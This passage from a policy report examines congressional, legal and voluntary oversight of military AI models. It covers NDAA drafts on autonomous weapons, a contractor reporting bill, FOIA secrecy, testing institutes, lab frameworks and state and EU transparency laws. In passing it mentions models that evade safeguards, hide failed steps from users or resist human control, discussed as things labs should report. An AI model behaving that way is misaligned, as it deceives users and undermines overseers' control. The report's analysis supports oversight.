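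A standard assessment could be valuable if it measured what models refuse to do. The Pentagon could then compare Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on the same requests and record how tuning changed each one. But a committee of the department's own leaders would be assessing models the department has already chosen, so an outside check would require Congress to see the results, including the failures.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal year 2027, finished on June 10. The draft would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and set criteria for testing them. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of "target selection data and logic" and a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

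The record-keeping rule would help investigators most. After a strike on the wrong building, they could look up which data the system used, which version of the model was running and what the operator saw. Preserving the "logic" of a language model is harder. Its written explanation of a choice may not match the computation that produced the choice, so the military would also need to keep the inputs and the exact model, and rerun the case.

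Putting the review into law would also slightly strengthen OpenAI's contract. The contract's limit on autonomous weapons depends on outside rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy but not a statute. The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though, so the Pentagon could still argue about how much control the law requires. The committee's more specific demand for a way to intervene would leave less room for that argument.

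Much of this language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credited Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. Adam Schiff had proposed separate design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

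The committee was less willing to restrict the Pentagon on other issues. It urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. The labs' contracts most need backing from Congress on surveillance, because of the gap in the law on purchased data.

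The committee also made the testing office responsible for ensuring that the systems work as expected against an adversary who adapts. That would be sensible if the office were fully staffed, but with a third of its present budget, it would have to test fewer systems or test them less thoroughly.

### Where the 2027 bill stands

The committee formally reported the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on June 15, but Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to add strong limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

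The latest text is a House draft dated December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", and another on an alternative testing route for designated programs. It would also create a pilot program for tools that protect the data in AI systems. Anadolu Agency's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* reported that negotiators were still settling the final bill that week. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons will bind the Pentagon only if the text that both chambers pass and the president signs includes them.

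Congress also has ways to make officials comply. Field (2026) noted in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Lawmakers could use the same method to obtain the AI contracts, for example by withholding travel money from the under secretary's office until the armed services committees have unredacted copies. The committees could read those copies in a secure room, so the Pentagon would not have to publish anything.

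### A bill on reporting by large contractors

In October 2026 Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the secretary of defense 180 days to write reporting rules for AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the main duties.

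A covered company would tell the Pentagon who has access to its model weights and training, and what security it has. It would report serious security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious flaws or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of finding that the problem was material. It would also disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked to. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete.

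The bill would give the Pentagon much better information than the labs' voluntary briefings do. If a lab's own tests show that a model hides failed steps from its user, the lab may currently have no contractual duty to warn a military customer who runs the same model. The bill would require it to do so within about a week.

The bill's $100 million threshold could refer to either the ceilings of the 2025 prototype agreements or the much smaller sums committed. All four labs would qualify under the first reading, but perhaps none would qualify through those agreements under the second. The bill's sponsors should specify which they mean, because a company's lawyers could exploit the ambiguity.

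The bill would do little about misuse by the Pentagon itself. Labs would report to the Pentagon, but as Vincent describes the reporting duties, the Pentagon would not have to tell Congress or the labs how it uses the models. If a lab agreed to a Pentagon request for fewer refusals, the change would not obviously count as a flaw or an incident. On a classified network, the Pentagon would usually see a model's bad behavior before the lab did. The bill is much better suited to defending against spies and insider threats, which is mainly how Banks presented it.

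### Public records and the case for secrecy

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records and sue if the agency withholds them. The Intercept's lawsuit led to the only large set of contract papers that the government has released on these deals. The act doesn't cover records that only a company holds, so a reporter can't use it to request OpenAI's internal alerts.

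Several exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act apply to AI contracts. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It is generally enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Exemption 5 protects officials' internal deliberations, including many drafts. Drafts that the Pentagon exchanged with OpenAI are harder to withhold under this exemption because the company was negotiating for itself, not advising the government.

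Another law protects suppliers seeking "other transaction" agreements, the type the labs signed in 2025. For five years, the Pentagon does not have to release their proposals, or business plans and technical information they submitted in confidence. The protection does not cover every term of a signed agreement. It might cover a description of how a lab fine-tunes its model, but it normally should not cover a clause stating who may read prompts.

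A judge can make an agency justify each redaction and can privately read the text it blacked out. Agencies must also release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. But judges defer heavily to officials on classification, and a lawsuit can take years, which is slow given that labs replace their models every few months.

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew which model the Pentagon used to read intercepted messages could write messages to mislead it. Test results would show where the model fails, and a list of approved uses might reveal an operation or the existence of a program. Labs also have legitimate secrets, such as how they reduce refusals on one subject without affecting others. A company might offer the government better terms if its competitors could not read them.

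These reasons apply much less to the general terms. An enemy learns almost nothing useful from a clause that lets a lab suspend an account, or from one that requires the Pentagon to approve changes to a filter. OpenAI published its contract's main clauses on weapons and surveillance without losing the contract, which makes it hard to justify keeping the "System Oversight" section entirely secret. Publication also let critics find the weakness on commercially purchased data within days, and OpenAI then negotiated new wording.

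Secrecy has also spread to safety measures. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret measures, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc". People outside the arrangement can't judge whether a secret measure works, and may not know whether the government has promised the companies anything in return. Some security details should still stay secret, since publishing how a lab detects attempts to steal its weights would help thieves.

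It would be reasonable to publish the permissions, the monitoring rights and the procedure for changing safeguards, and to withhold missions, technical methods and detailed test results. Cleared congressional staff could read the withheld material. The government could still classify a particular clause, but it would have to explain to those staff how publishing it would help an enemy.

### The government testing institutes

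The US and British governments each have an institute that tests advanced models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with the labs. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model.

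The labs sometimes let the institutes test models with safeguards switched off. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described giving government testers versions with reduced protections. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. With the refusals removed, they can measure that ability, then check separately how well the safeguards block such answers.

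Testing a model without refusals shows roughly the most harm that the underlying model could help with, but it does not replace testing a military version. The important facts about Claude Gov are which refusals remain and whether the changes had side effects. Its users also have data and tools that ordinary testers lack. Neither institute appears to have published an evaluation of Claude Gov, OpenAI's Mission Models or Google's classified version of Gemini.

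The American institute could probably do this work if the Pentagon and the labs agreed, since government employees can get clearances. It would be independent of the models' users, although it belongs to the same administration. Britain's institute would have a harder time, because its testers would need access to some of the most sensitive American systems. It could more easily examine a version made for Britain's own forces.

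### The labs' safety frameworks

Each of the four labs has published a safety framework describing how it will handle its models' most dangerous abilities. These frameworks mostly concern extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and self-improving AI. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covered large-scale manipulation and models that resist human control. xAI's 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control.

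None of these three frameworks sets limits for conventional targeting or domestic surveillance, the two subjects of the Pentagon dispute. The labs wrote them to deal with catastrophes and left ordinary misuse to their usage policies. A lab could therefore follow its framework completely while supplying a model that helps plan airstrikes, and readers can't learn anything about those two uses from the fact that a government version complies with a safety framework.

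The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, if it set criteria for those users and showed that other controls gave equivalent assurance. Those controls could include vetting and monitoring users and keeping logs. The provision applied at AI Safety Level 3, one level above the models that Anthropic's published government exceptions covered. Anthropic could have applied the same reasoning to Claude Gov, but it would have had to rely on the Pentagon's vetting and logs.

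The labs also publish system cards, which report test results for new public models. Anthropic does not appear to have published one for Claude Gov, nor OpenAI for a Mission Model. Without mentioning any military task, a short public report could give the model's refusal rates for ordinary dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, before and after the lab customizes it for the government. Of everything the labs could disclose by themselves, outsiders would probably learn the most about safety and the least about operations from this.

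### Transparency laws

California turned some of these voluntary practices into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

A government version could fall under this law. Making a model available to a customer counts as deploying it, and a lab that retrains a model to refuse far less has arguably modified it substantially. The report would have to list the model's intended uses and generally applicable restrictions, but not necessarily an exception for one agency. The lab could also redact what it had to for national security, but it would have to describe and justify the redactions as far as that concern allowed, and keep the unredacted information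 for five years.

Two other provisions of the law make larger allowances for the federal government. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a lab's framework need not address a lawful military operation, even one that causes catastrophic harm. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon's agreement forbade a lab to reveal that a model existed, the lab could argue that it did not have to report on that model to California.

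California's SB 53 requires labs to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The rule is less useful on classified networks, where a lab may never learn of an incident. SB 53 also protects employees who work on such risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. That protection could help an employee who objected to how a lab had trained a government version of its model, but it does not permit anyone to disclose classified information.

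Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it follows much of California's approach. It gives labs 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the labs. Its main duties begin in January 2027, so it is not yet known whether labs will be willing to disclose government versions under it.

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems made available or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. Mistral, for example, sells to both civilian and military customers. The Act covers the general-purpose models it sells on the European market, as well as an assistant that a health ministry builds with one. A version that the French armed forces fine-tune and use only for defense would fall outside the Act, even if it started from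 the same weights. If the civilian police later used that version for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use.
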